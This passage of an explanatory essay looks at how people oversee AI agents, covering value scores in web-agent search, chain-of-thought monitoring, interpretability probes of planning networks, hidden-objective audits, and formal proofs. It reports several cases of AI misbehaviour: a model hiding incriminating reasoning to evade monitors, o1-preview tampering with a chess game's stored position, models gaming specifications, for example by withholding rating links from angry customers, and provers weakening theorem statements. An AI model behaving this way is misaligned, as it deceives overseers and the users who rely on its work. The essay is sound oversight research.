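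Koh and colleagues suggest blocking actions that can't be undone, or training a world model to simulate them. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach further. Its agent scores an action before carrying it out and postpones risky ones, such as pressing most kinds of button. After acting, it checks the browser's network traffic to see whether the action changed anything on the server. If so, it discards the rest of the tree, because the earlier pages may no longer be valid.

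Only about 37% of the actions the agent flagged in advance made a lasting change. Most of the warnings were therefore false alarms, but they would give a human overseer a sensible place to step in. She could let the agent browse freely and ask it to wait for approval before doing anything that might be permanent. Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that the check can miss unusual cases.

### What a score of 0.8 means

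In Koh and colleagues' system, GPT-4o looks at recent screenshots and the agent's actions and gives one of three verdicts. A finished task counts as 1, an unfinished task that seems to be on the right track counts as 0.5, and a failure counts as 0. The program collects 20 verdicts on the same page and averages them. If $n_1$ of the verdicts are "finished" and $n_{0.5}$ are "on the right track", the score is

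$$v = \frac{n_1 + 0.5\,n_{0.5}}{20}$$

A page can score 0.8 from 16 verdicts of "finished" and four of "failed", or from 12 of "finished" and eight of "on the right track". In the first case, GPT-4o's verdicts conflict on whether the agent has failed, while in the second they differ only on how far it has got. A supervisor who sees only the average can't tell these cases apart.

*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (March 2026) describes the score as an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal, with a value of 1 for reaching it. The score is therefore not a forecast that the agent will succeed 80% of the time. An agent that has filled in every field of a form except a password it doesn't have is close to finishing, but has little chance of doing so.

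WebOperator's scores have yet another meaning, because they combine estimated progress on the task with agreement among proposals. Before starting, GPT-4o writes a checklist of steps for the task. For each proposed action, it then estimates how likely each step is to be complete, with half credit for steps in progress, and the program averages the results. When two proposals amount to the same action, the program adds their scores. In an example from the paper, actions A and C are equivalent and score 0.4 each, while B scores 0.5. The merged action gets 0.8 and beats B. Three equivalent proposals at 0.5 each would total 1.5, so a merged score isn't a probability.

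| System | Where the score comes from | What 0.8 could mean |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, on a scale from 0 to 1 | A forecast of the game's result | An average result of 0.8 in games like those it trained on |
| Koh and colleagues' agent | 20 verdicts from a language model | 16 verdicts of success and 4 of failure |
| WebOperator, single action | The model's estimates for its own checklist | Most items look complete or in progress |
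| WebOperator, merged action | The sum of several such scores | The model proposed the same action twice, at 0.4 each time |

The checklist does help oversight, because a supervisor can read what the scores will reward before the agent starts. She might notice, say, that the complaints agent's list includes closing the case but not answering the customer's question. She would still depend on GPT-4o to judge each item. The same model often proposes the actions and scores them, as in *Branch-and-Browse* (2025), another agent that searches web pages. If it misreads a page when choosing an action, it may well misread it again when scoring the result.

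Koh and colleagues could measure how much the imperfect scores lowered the agent's success rate, because each test task came with a program that checked whether the agent had completed it. On 200 tasks, the agent succeeded 24.5% of the time without search, 37.0% when it searched with GPT-4o's scores, and 43.5% when it searched with the checking program's scores. The program's scores helped even though they gave no credit for partial progress. But the agent still failed more than half the tasks with them, so bad scores weren't the only obstacle. The model also has to propose the right actions, and the search has to reach far enough.

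### Why tree search is hard for language models

Dihan and colleagues tested the parts of their system one at a time on 155 tasks. Without tree search, the agent completed 54.84% of them. Adding an ordinary tree search reduced this to 51.61%, and further improvements, mainly in how the agent chose its next action, raised it to 60.00%. The drop is only five tasks and could be chance, but it suggests that search alone doesn't guarantee better decisions.

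On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang gave two reasons why search works so well in Go. The program can find out for certain who won, which lets it train a value network good enough to cut the search short. Go also has few enough moves for the selection rule to work well. Language lacks both advantages. A model can continue a letter in so many ways that it will probably never produce the same continuation twice, so the visit counts that guide AlphaZero's search would rarely go above one.

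AlphaZero's selection formula shows what goes wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely next sentences, each with a probability of 0.001, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 2. A sentence the search hasn't tried starts with a score of 0, and after $n$ visits its exploration bonus is

$$2 \times 0.001 \times \sqrt{n}$$

If the first sentence tried keeps scoring 0.6, the search tries no other sentence until the bonus reaches 0.6, which takes about 90,000 visits. Jang thinks a rule like this might be too greedy for reasoning and might favour obvious thoughts that are correct but don't solve the problem. Raising the constant would make the search try more sentences, but each would get only one or two scores, too few for random errors to cancel out.

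Web pages are easier to search than free text because they offer a limited number of things to click. Koh and colleagues sample 20 suggestions from the model, count how many are identical, and keep the five most common. Twenty drafts of a letter would probably all differ, leaving no duplicates to count. Even on the web, searching 20 pages can take up to 20 times as many calls to the model as acting without search. Trying an action can also change the website, so the agent can't try out each step hundreds of times as AlphaZero does.

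Jang doesn't rule out a comeback for tree structures in reasoning. He said that Google researchers had tried them in 2023 or 2024 and that nobody yet knows whether they can work. He expects them to suit mathematics better than business negotiation, because a person doing mathematics can back up from a failed step and try another, while a negotiation isn't much like a tree.

### Reading a chain of thought

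Many of today's language-model agents instead write a chain of thought, working text they produce before they answer or act. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, suggested to Jang that this already resembles a search, since a model may try an approach that fails, then go back and try another. Jang agreed that models produce something that looks like human reasoning without an explicit search tree. For an overseer, this text is now the closest thing to AlphaZero's search record.

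An agent's written reasoning is better than AlphaZero's search tree in one respect, because it can include reasons, which the tree leaves out. If the complaints agent writes that it will promise delivery on Friday because the supervisor can't check the date, the supervisor can recognise the lie. None of the flaws in Tug of War revealed a motive like this.

The case for monitoring this text depends on the model needing it. When a problem is too long to solve in one pass through the network, the model has to write some of its reasoning in words and read it back. A person or another AI model can then check that reasoning for signs of trouble. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has said that such monitoring helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour in its models.

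But a chain of thought can leave things out. AlphaZero's search tree contains the visit counts that determine its move, whereas a language model's action also depends on calculations inside the network that never become text. Training a model based on its chain of thought may also change what it writes there. If developers penalise it for mentioning that it plans to cheat, it may stop mentioning the plan but continue to cheat. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues called chain-of-thought monitoring a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee AI agents.

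OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

These results come mostly from tests in which people told Astra to evade its monitors, so they show what it can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also says that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But to the extent that these flags rely on the chain of thought, a model would also receive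 fewer of them if it left more incriminating information out of it.

Some safety experts are more worried about what other developers will do next. Astra uses a looped transformer, which can pass its internal calculations through the same layers several times before producing the next word, so more of the reasoning can happen without appearing in the text. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. They weren't necessarily saying that it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

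OpenAI says it still aims to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, but it concludes from the Astra results that developers also need ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading what it writes.

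## Can an agent's objective be found inside its network?

If reading what a model writes is not enough, an auditor can look at the calculations that produce the writing. Anyone with a copy of a network can print every number it computes, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. If they could find the complaints agent's objective among them, its supervisor could compare it with the company's objective, which would substitute for the missing rulebook. So far, researchers have had much more success finding plans than objectives.

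### Planning without a search tree

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban by trial and error, without giving it a search procedure or a world model. The network still behaved as if it planned. Its success rate rose by 4.7% when it had six extra steps to compute before its first move.

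Such a network has no explicit search tree. To find out whether it plans, researchers have to find the plan in its activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the network runs. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with linear probes, simple formulas that each predict one fact from the activations.

In Bush and colleagues' network, each layer has 32 activations for every square of the board. They wanted to know in which direction the agent would next push a box off a given square, if it ever would. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. For each answer $k$, the probe has 32 weights $w_k$, which it multiplies by the square's activations $g$ and adds up:

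$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

The probe predicts the answer with the highest total. Suppose a square had only three activations, 2, −1 and 1. With weights of 1, 0 and 1, "left" would total 3. With weights of 0, 1 and 1, "never" would total 0, so the probe would predict "left".

The researchers let the agent play 3,000 games and recorded its activations. They then adjusted the probe's weights to match its predictions as closely as possible to what the agent did later in each game. On new levels, the probes predicted the agent's future moves and pushes far better than similar probes that received only the board. This comparison is important because a sufficiently complicated probe could work out a plan itself, although a formula with 160 weights almost certainly can't.

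When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They could also see the network extend several routes at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels it began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that a network holds but doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent follows the plan they had decoded by changing that plan. They added the probe's weights for a chosen direction to a square's activations, which should make the network treat that direction as planned. They built levels with a short route and a long route, and tried to make the agent take the long one. For comparison, they also tried random weights of similar size.

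| What the researchers redirected | Layer | Success with the probe's weights | Success with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The agent's own route | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| The agent's own route | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The route of a box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| The route of a box | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| The route of a box | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied a lot between sets of random weights, but the probe's weights worked better in every layer. The agent therefore seems to act on the plan that the probe reads.

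In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a similar plan in their own copy of the network, using much harder levels. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The agent sometimes walked in circles before making a move it couldn't undo. The decoded plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so the circles seem to give the network more time to compute. An overseer who watched only the moves might have mistaken the circling for a fault.

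Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search, which compares several plans and picks the one with the highest value. They looked for a number representing each plan's value and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense. This is disappointing for anyone looking for an objective, which should show up in whatever the network uses to choose between plans.

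### Path channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) came closer in a follow-up study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, where they could read the plan without a probe. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, each laid out like the board. They inspected all of them and identified 59 "path channels" that held parts of the plan. In a channel for pushing boxes to the right, for example, a high number on a square means a box on that square will go right.

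To check these labels, they erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, and the network's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced the solve rate by only 10.5%. The difference wasn't only due to there being more path channels, because erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

The researchers then worked out how the network builds a route, by reading the weights that connect the channels.

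1. Weights that respond to boxes, targets and the agent put high numbers next to them, which start the routes.
2. Other weights copy a high number to the next square in the same direction, or more weakly around a corner. The routes grow until they reach a target or an obstacle.
3. A wall produces negative numbers. The same weights that extended the route carry these back along it, which erases the last few steps and lets another route grow.
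4. If two directions compete on one square, each reduces the other, and the stronger one soon wins.

To test the third step, the researchers changed the negative numbers at a wall to positive ones. The network then planned a route straight through the wall. They tested the second step by multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4, which kept long routes stable. The network had trained only on boards 10 squares wide, but with this change it solved a level 40 squares wide. An explanation that lets people predict the effects of such changes is much stronger than one that only fits the network's past behaviour.

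The path channels also work something like a value function, since the strongest numbers in them determine which route the agent takes. In training, the agent got 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and it lost 1 for each box it pushed off a target and 0.1 for every step. But the numbers in the path channels don't depend on a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because routes grow a few squares at a time and the shorter one connects first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer route.

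An observer would probably conclude from the agent's moves that it had learned to avoid the cost of extra steps, but that cost seems to be missing from the values the network uses to choose a route. Nobody planted this harmless example of the gap between a reward function and what training produces. The researchers could recognise it only because they knew the reward function. Even in a network of 1.29 million parameters, they couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels.

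### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger network that hadn't been trained for the experiment. They used the 109-million-parameter policy network from the chess engine Leela without the engine's usual search, so the network chose each move in a single pass.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it didn't, because these were likely to require thinking ahead. They trained a probe to predict the player's best move after the opponent's reply, and it was right 92% of the time. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights was right only 15% of the time, so the first probe's accuracy depended on what Leela had learned.

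The researchers also used activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activations with those from a slightly different input. If the output changes a lot, the replaced activations carried information that the network needed. The researchers took the replacements from the same puzzle with a small alteration, such as an extra piece, that affected Leela's choice far more than the weaker network's. Replacing the activations on the square where the solution's third move (the player's second) would land reduced the odds of the correct move by an amount that would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares not directly involved in the alteration or in the solution's first and third moves, replacing the activations on the most sensitive one would on average have lowered it only to about 37%.

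The researchers also found one component that passes information from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate move. They set one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less.

These experiments followed one line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports evidence that it does, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position. In a post about *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner wrote that its findings were scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety".

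### When the network finds the answer and plays something else

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports thousands of positions where the look-ahead inside Leela reaches a winning move but Leela plays a different one. An overseer who had found the look-ahead therefore couldn't always use it to predict Leela's move.

Researchers took the activations after each of Leela's 15 layers and passed them through the part of the network that normally turns the last layer into a move. This shows which move Leela would choose if it stopped at that layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer gave the winning move and the final layer replaced it with a worse one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on them. The look-ahead still worked, and a probe could still read the later move with up to 79% accuracy.

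The winning moves were mostly aggressive, and 87.3% of the puzzles involved sacrificing a piece. In 68.3% of cases, Leela replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour cautious play, which is sensible in most games. They adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

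The reward function didn't cause Leela's failures on the forgotten puzzles. On these puzzles, the search that generates Leela's training data gave the winning move an average of 93.1% of its visits, so training would have taught the network to play these moves if such positions had come up. In 97% of the puzzles, Leela's value network also rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move its policy network chose.

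The CoinRun agent also had a value network and a policy network that disagreed once the coin moved. If parts of a network can have different objectives, finding an objective in one part isn't enough to predict what the agent will do. Leela's full program often corrects the last layer's mistake because its search compares the two moves, though it needs more simulations than if the last layer hadn't changed the answer. An agent that acts directly on its policy network has no search to correct the mistake.

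### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

An objective in the open world would involve concepts such as fairness or honesty, so finding it in a network would also require finding how the network represents those concepts. Chess has many concepts to test for, and McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for them in a network trained without human games.

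"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" treats a concept as any formula that turns a chess position into a number. Many of the formulas, such as those for king safety and mobility, came from the 2016 version of Stockfish. The researchers wrote another 116 for narrower features, such as whether a piece is pinned. They trained probes to predict each number from AlphaZero's activations, using up to 100,000 positions from human games.

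All of this information is already in the position, since the formulas need nothing else. The probes measure whether the network has put it into a form that a simple formula can read, so the researchers compared them with probes trained directly on the board. Many concepts were easier to predict from AlphaZero's activations than from the board, which suggests that the network had computed something useful about them.

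McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimate from the human concepts. Early in training, the main predictor was which pieces each side had. King safety and mobility became important much later. These results show a chess player some of the considerations that tend to accompany a high or low value, which AlphaZero's single score leaves out. The probes didn't capture everything, and the researchers stress that their method shows only correlation, so a network's score might rise with king safety even if the network doesn't use king safety to compute it.

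### Concepts that people didn't have

If probes find only concepts that people can already define, they will miss any that a network has invented. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used AlphaZero's search tree to look for such concepts. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had examined and rejected, assuming that some concept explained the preference.

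Let $z_t^+$ be the activations at step $t$ of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ those at the same step of a rejected line. In the simplest case, the researchers look for the vector $v$ with the smallest total of absolute weights that satisfies

$$v \cdot z_t^+ \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{at every step } t$$

Suppose each position has two activations. The preferred line goes through (4, 1) and (3, 2), and the rejected line through (4, 0) and (5, 1). A vector that uses only the second number gives 1 and 2 for the preferred line and 0 and 1 for the rejected one, so it satisfies the condition. A vector that uses only the first number fails at the second step, where it gives 3 for the preferred line and 5 for the rejected one. In practice, the researchers also compared the preferred line with several rejected ones and required a small margin between the lines, since otherwise a vector of zeros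 would satisfy the condition.

This produced many candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues filtered them by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then testing whether it chose the same moves as the final version in new positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because activations from human games could account for them as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

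Four top grandmasters then studied positions based on the surviving concepts. After seeing AlphaZero's moves in example positions, all four found its choices more often than before. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook, but AlphaZero moved its queen back to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood such plans.

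The study shows that people can learn from a network's concepts even when the concepts have no name. It compared only four players with their own earlier results, so it doesn't show how much of their improvement came from the concepts rather than from practice.

The method takes AlphaZero's ratings of the lines as given. For chess, its victories are a good reason to trust them.

### Where the labels came from

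The researchers in these studies needed examples with known answers. Some of those would also be available to the supervisor of the complaints agent.

| Study | What the researchers looked for | Source of the answers | Could the supervisor get them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | The agent's future moves | What the agent did later | Yes, from records of its work |
| Jenner and colleagues | The best move after the opponent's reply | Published puzzle solutions | Only if somebody knows the best reply to a complaint |
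| McGrath and colleagues | King safety, mobility and similar concepts | Formulas written by chess programmers | For facts such as a missed delivery, but not for fairness |
| Schut and colleagues | Concepts behind preferred plans | AlphaZero's own search | If the agent searches, but they would reflect its scores |

The first row is the most encouraging. A probe for what an agent will do next can be trained without a rulebook, because the agent's later actions show whether the predictions were right. The supervisor could train one to warn her that the agent was about to offer a refund, even if the agent's written reasoning didn't mention a refund. She would have trouble training one for an action the agent had never taken, such as deleting a complaint, because she would have no examples.

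A researcher would have trouble training a probe for an agent's objective. She would need correctly labeled examples of agents that value fairness and agents that only value looking fair, and if she could already tell them apart reliably, she would hardly need the probe. In Sokoban, researchers knew that the boxes had to reach the targets, and in chess they knew that checkmate wins, so they never had to discover the objective.

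### Audits of a planted objective

Researchers can get around the shortage of labels by giving a model an objective and asking other people to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model on documents describing supposed errors in reward models, such as a tendency to overrate recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others it had only read about, so it seemed to have learned the general aim of doing whatever reward models rate highly.

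Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the model had learned it. Three found the objective, using prompts designed to elicit it, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. People label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, so they don't need to decide in advance what to look for. The fourth team, which failed, could only chat with the model and had neither its parameters nor its training data.

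This is better evidence for the supervisor than the chess and Sokoban studies, because the teams had to discover an objective rather than confirm one. That objective would also worry her, since the complaints agent learns from a reward model too. The result suggests that auditors should have access to the network and its training data, which outside auditors of commercial models often lack.

Success at finding a planted objective may still be a poor guide to success at finding an unknown one. Marks and colleagues taught the objective partly through written documents, so the training data contained a description of it in English. No such description existed in training for the CoinRun agent's tendency to run right or the Sokoban network's indifference to extra steps. Objectives that arise by accident may also be a mixture of habits that no short sentence describes. The organisers could tell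 each team whether its answer was right, whereas auditors of an ordinary model have to decide when to stop looking.

How much this matters depends on what people conclude from an audit that finds nothing. Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a hidden objective, and $d$ the probability that the audit finds one if it exists. If auditors never raise a false alarm, the probability that a model with a clean report has a hidden objective is

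$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + 1 - p}$$

Suppose the probability $p$ that a model has a hidden objective is 20% before an audit. If auditors find such objectives with probability $d$ = 75%, as the success of three teams out of four might suggest, a clean report reduces the probability of a hidden objective to about 6%. If $d$ is only 25% for objectives that arise by accident, a clean report reduces it to about 16%. Tests with planted objectives estimate $d$ for the kind of objective that researchers know how to plant. Auditors could get a more relevant estimate from models whose objectives went wrong during ordinary training, but only after somebody had found out by other means what had gone wrong.

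### Retargeting the search

Engineers who find a wrong objective in a network still have to replace it. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed a method he summed up as "just retarget the search". He assumes that a capable enough network will develop a general-purpose search, which can look for ways to achieve whatever target it receives. Engineers would find this search and the place where it takes in its target, then find the network's own representation of what people want and connect it to the search as the new target.

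Something similar is easy in AlphaZero because the search is ordinary code, separate from the value network. A programmer can keep the search and replace the network with one trained on different rules, as Tomašev and colleagues did to test variants of chess. Wentworth's proposal requires a trained network to contain a similar division that no programmer put there.

The Sokoban network plans, and researchers can read and change its plans, but its goal doesn't seem to be stored in one place where they could replace it. The weights that start a route respond directly to target squares on the board. To make the network push boxes somewhere else, engineers would have to alter those weights or disguise other squares as targets. Changing a plan isn't enough either. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the network into a worse plan and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better one and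 followed that. A larger network might have a more general search with a separate goal, but researchers studying Leela have not yet found one.

Retargeting also depends on the network having a concept close enough to what people want. Wentworth thinks this is plausible, based on his natural abstraction hypothesis that very different minds will tend to arrive at the same concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. The chess studies offer some support, since AlphaZero learned something like king safety without seeing a human game. But McGrath and colleagues could reconstruct many human concepts only incompletely, and Schut and colleagues found concepts in AlphaZero that human games didn't account for. A rough match is good enough for explaining a move, but it may not be enough for a search that tries thousands of plans, which could exploit the errors as it can those of a flawed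 reward model.

The complaints agent's network might represent what is fair to customers, what customers believe is fair, and what the supervisor will approve. Engineers would have to choose which of these concepts to connect to the search. In most of the letters the supervisor has read, all three would lead to the same reply. To find out which one they had connected, the engineers would need cases where the three differ, and someone who already knew the fair answer in each.

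## Is a checkable target enough outside a game?

A program can judge whether an answer is right for some tasks outside games. It can check a formal mathematical proof, run the tests that new software must pass, or record a measurement, such as the exam results on which Silver and Sutton would base rewards. Of these, formal proof is the closest to chess.

### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose core program, the kernel, checks every step. They usually build a proof from tactics, short commands that each simplify or rearrange the remaining problem. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe how they adapted AlphaZero's design to choose tactics, producing the theorem prover AlphaProof. Silver and Sutton use AlphaProof as an example.

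AlphaProof treats the known facts and remaining goals as the board position and each tactic as a move. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and scores the position, and a tree search uses both. The agent loses one point for each tactic, so the score predicts how many more steps the proof needs. When a tactic splits the problem into parts, only the longest part counts. If one part needs three more tactics and the other needs seven, the correct score is −7, not −10. Like AlphaZero's forecasts, these scores have a definite meaning, and a finished proof shows how accurate they were.

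Mathematics has no single starting position from which an agent could reach every problem by playing against itself, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of problems. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million statements in Lean, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them. Many of the translations may have been wrong, but this did little harm in training, because AlphaProof could still practise on a mistranslated problem. People translated the test problems by hand.

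Increasing the search from two minutes to twelve hours on one of Google's AI chips raised the share of problems solved by more than ten percentage points on two of the hardest test sets. Unlike a longer search against a reward model, a longer proof search doesn't turn up more overrated answers, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof. A supervisor doesn't have to understand the proof, only be sure that it proves the right statement.

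### Statements that don't mean what their author meant

Getting the statement right is harder than it sounds. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. (An interval that includes both its endpoints is a compact set.) A correct version requires the set $K$ to contain at least one point, and then claims

$$\exists x \in K \;\; \forall y \in K : \; f(y) \le f(x)$$

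In words, some point $x$ has a value at least as high as every other point's. The paper compares this statement with two versions that look almost the same.

| Version | What goes wrong | What a prover would find |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Nothing | A real proof |
| Leaves out the condition that $K$ contains a point | It is false, because an empty set has no highest point | A disproof |
| Swaps the order to "for every $y$ there is an $x$" | It is trivially true, because $x$ can be $y$ itself | A proof in a step or two |

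A prover that also tries to disprove statements, as AlphaProof did in training, could expose the second version. The third is more dangerous because it produces a valid proof of a worthless statement, which a person in a hurry might mistake for a proof of the intended theorem. The paper's pilot study found that 19% of the statements a leading translation system produced from graduate-level analysis had drifted from their intended meaning. If the errors were independent, ten such statements would all be right only about 12% of the time.

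*Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes Lean files that compiled without containing the theorem its researchers wanted. One file was empty. Another defined the central concept as simply "true", which got past a check for empty files. After the researchers tightened the check again, the system produced a correct definition but left out the theorem. Other files had a placeholder hidden inside a definition or proved only half of a two-way claim.

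These failures are most likely when the same agent writes the statement and then has to prove it, since a weaker statement is easier to prove. The AI system in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) is told not to weaken a claim to make it easier to prove. If a proof is too hard, it is told to leave the proof open and mark the gap with Lean's "sorry", because "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem".

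*AIProver* (2026) has its agent compare the original theorem with the Lean statement clause by clause, then check the Lean statement for anything the original lacks, such as an added assumption. But this comparison relies on a language model's reading of both. Some automatic tools look for statements that are trivially true or have counterexamples, but *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that detecting many defects takes more understanding of meaning than these tools have.

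Suppose a company wants proof that its refund software pays every customer whose parcel arrives more than two weeks late. The formal rule calculates the delay from the delivery date and treats a parcel without a delivery date as not late. The software could satisfy this rule without ever refunding anyone whose parcel was lost. The proof would be valid, and only someone who thought about lost parcels would see that the rule was wrong.

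### What the rules of a game forbid

The rules of chess determine both who wins and which moves are legal, and AlphaZero's search can only choose legal moves. AlphaZero can't move an opponent's king or edit the position, because its search tree contains no such action. Lean restricts AlphaProof in a similar way. AlphaProof acts only through tactics, so it can't replace a hard theorem with an easier one halfway through a proof.

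The list of allowed moves has to be sound too. The five-in-a-row program crashed its opponents with moves that its programmer had allowed without foreseeing their effect. AlphaZero never had an opportunity to cheat, so its clean record is weak evidence about how a similar agent would behave with more freedom.

In early 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, which was far stronger than any of them. According to Fortune (2025), the models played Black and entered their moves through a shell, a program that accepts general computer commands. This let them do much more than make legal moves. TIME reported results for seven models, each of which played hundreds of games between 10 January and 13 February.

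| Model | Tried to cheat without a hint from the researchers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 37% of trials |
| DeepSeek R1 | 11% of trials |
| OpenAI o1, OpenAI o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, QwQ-32B-Preview | None |

Only o1-preview succeeded at cheating, in 6% of trials, or about one in six of its attempts. In one game that it was losing, it changed the stored position in its own favour, and Stockfish resigned. Fortune also reported that some models asked a copy of Stockfish for their moves. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to cheat only after the researchers prompted them.

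Wider access can make tampering a better strategy than fair play. Suppose an agent would beat Stockfish fairly once in 1,000 games, and tampering would work once in six. On AlphaZero's scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, ignoring draws, fair play is worth −0.998 on average and tampering −0.67. If the score depends only on the recorded result, an agent that maximises it should tamper. An agent limited to AlphaZero's list of moves could not.

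The models in the experiment weren't necessarily calculating anything like this. But o1-preview wrote in its working notes that the task was to win, and "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". A person reading those notes would have had a good chance of stopping the tampering, while someone who saw only the result would have seen an impressive victory.

The percentages are rough. Developers can change models without telling the public, and o1-preview cheated more often in preliminary tests than in the main study, possibly because OpenAI had tightened its safeguards in between. Palisade thought its figure for R1 was probably too low, because R1's service was unstable during the study. People outside OpenAI also don't know whether o1 and o3-mini behaved well because of a general improvement or a narrow fix. The task was artificial too, since the models had almost no honest way to reach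 the goal the researchers gave them.

The remedy for a chess agent is simply to accept only legal moves. But an office assistant or a programming agent is useful largely because it can do things nobody listed in advance, so restricting it to a short list of permitted actions would remove much of its value.

### Gaming a score with permitted actions

Even a strict list wouldn't stop an agent from using a permitted action for a bad reason. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users didn't want. In one, the model handles customer complaints and is told to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. Its gaming rate is how much more often it leaves out the link for an angry customer than for a friendly one, so omitting it for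 30% of angry customers and 10% of friendly ones would give a rate of 20%.

| Setting | How a model can game it | Could a fixed rule prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Withhold the rating link from angry customers | Yes, if the software sends the link itself |
| Sales | Record an invalid sale to reach a quota | Often, if the sales tool can check each sale |
| Data entry | Invent a summary of an article that is missing | Only if the software notices the empty file |
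| Email | Tell the user to ignore a message recommending a rival assistant | Hardly, since ignoring messages is part of the job |

Every leading model in the study gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least. The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and found that gaming rose by 32% to 170% in relative terms. On average, gaming roughly quadrupled in the coding settings but rose by only 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect skill, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the complicated tasks to cheat.

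Explicitly telling models not to exploit a feature of the task, or letting them give up on the task, reduced gaming considerably but did not eliminate it. The researchers say some of these settings are quite artificial, so the rates may not match those in ordinary use. The customer service setting is still a concern for the supervisor of the complaints agent, because a company would be likely to choose a measured reward such as a rating.

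### One model with three scores

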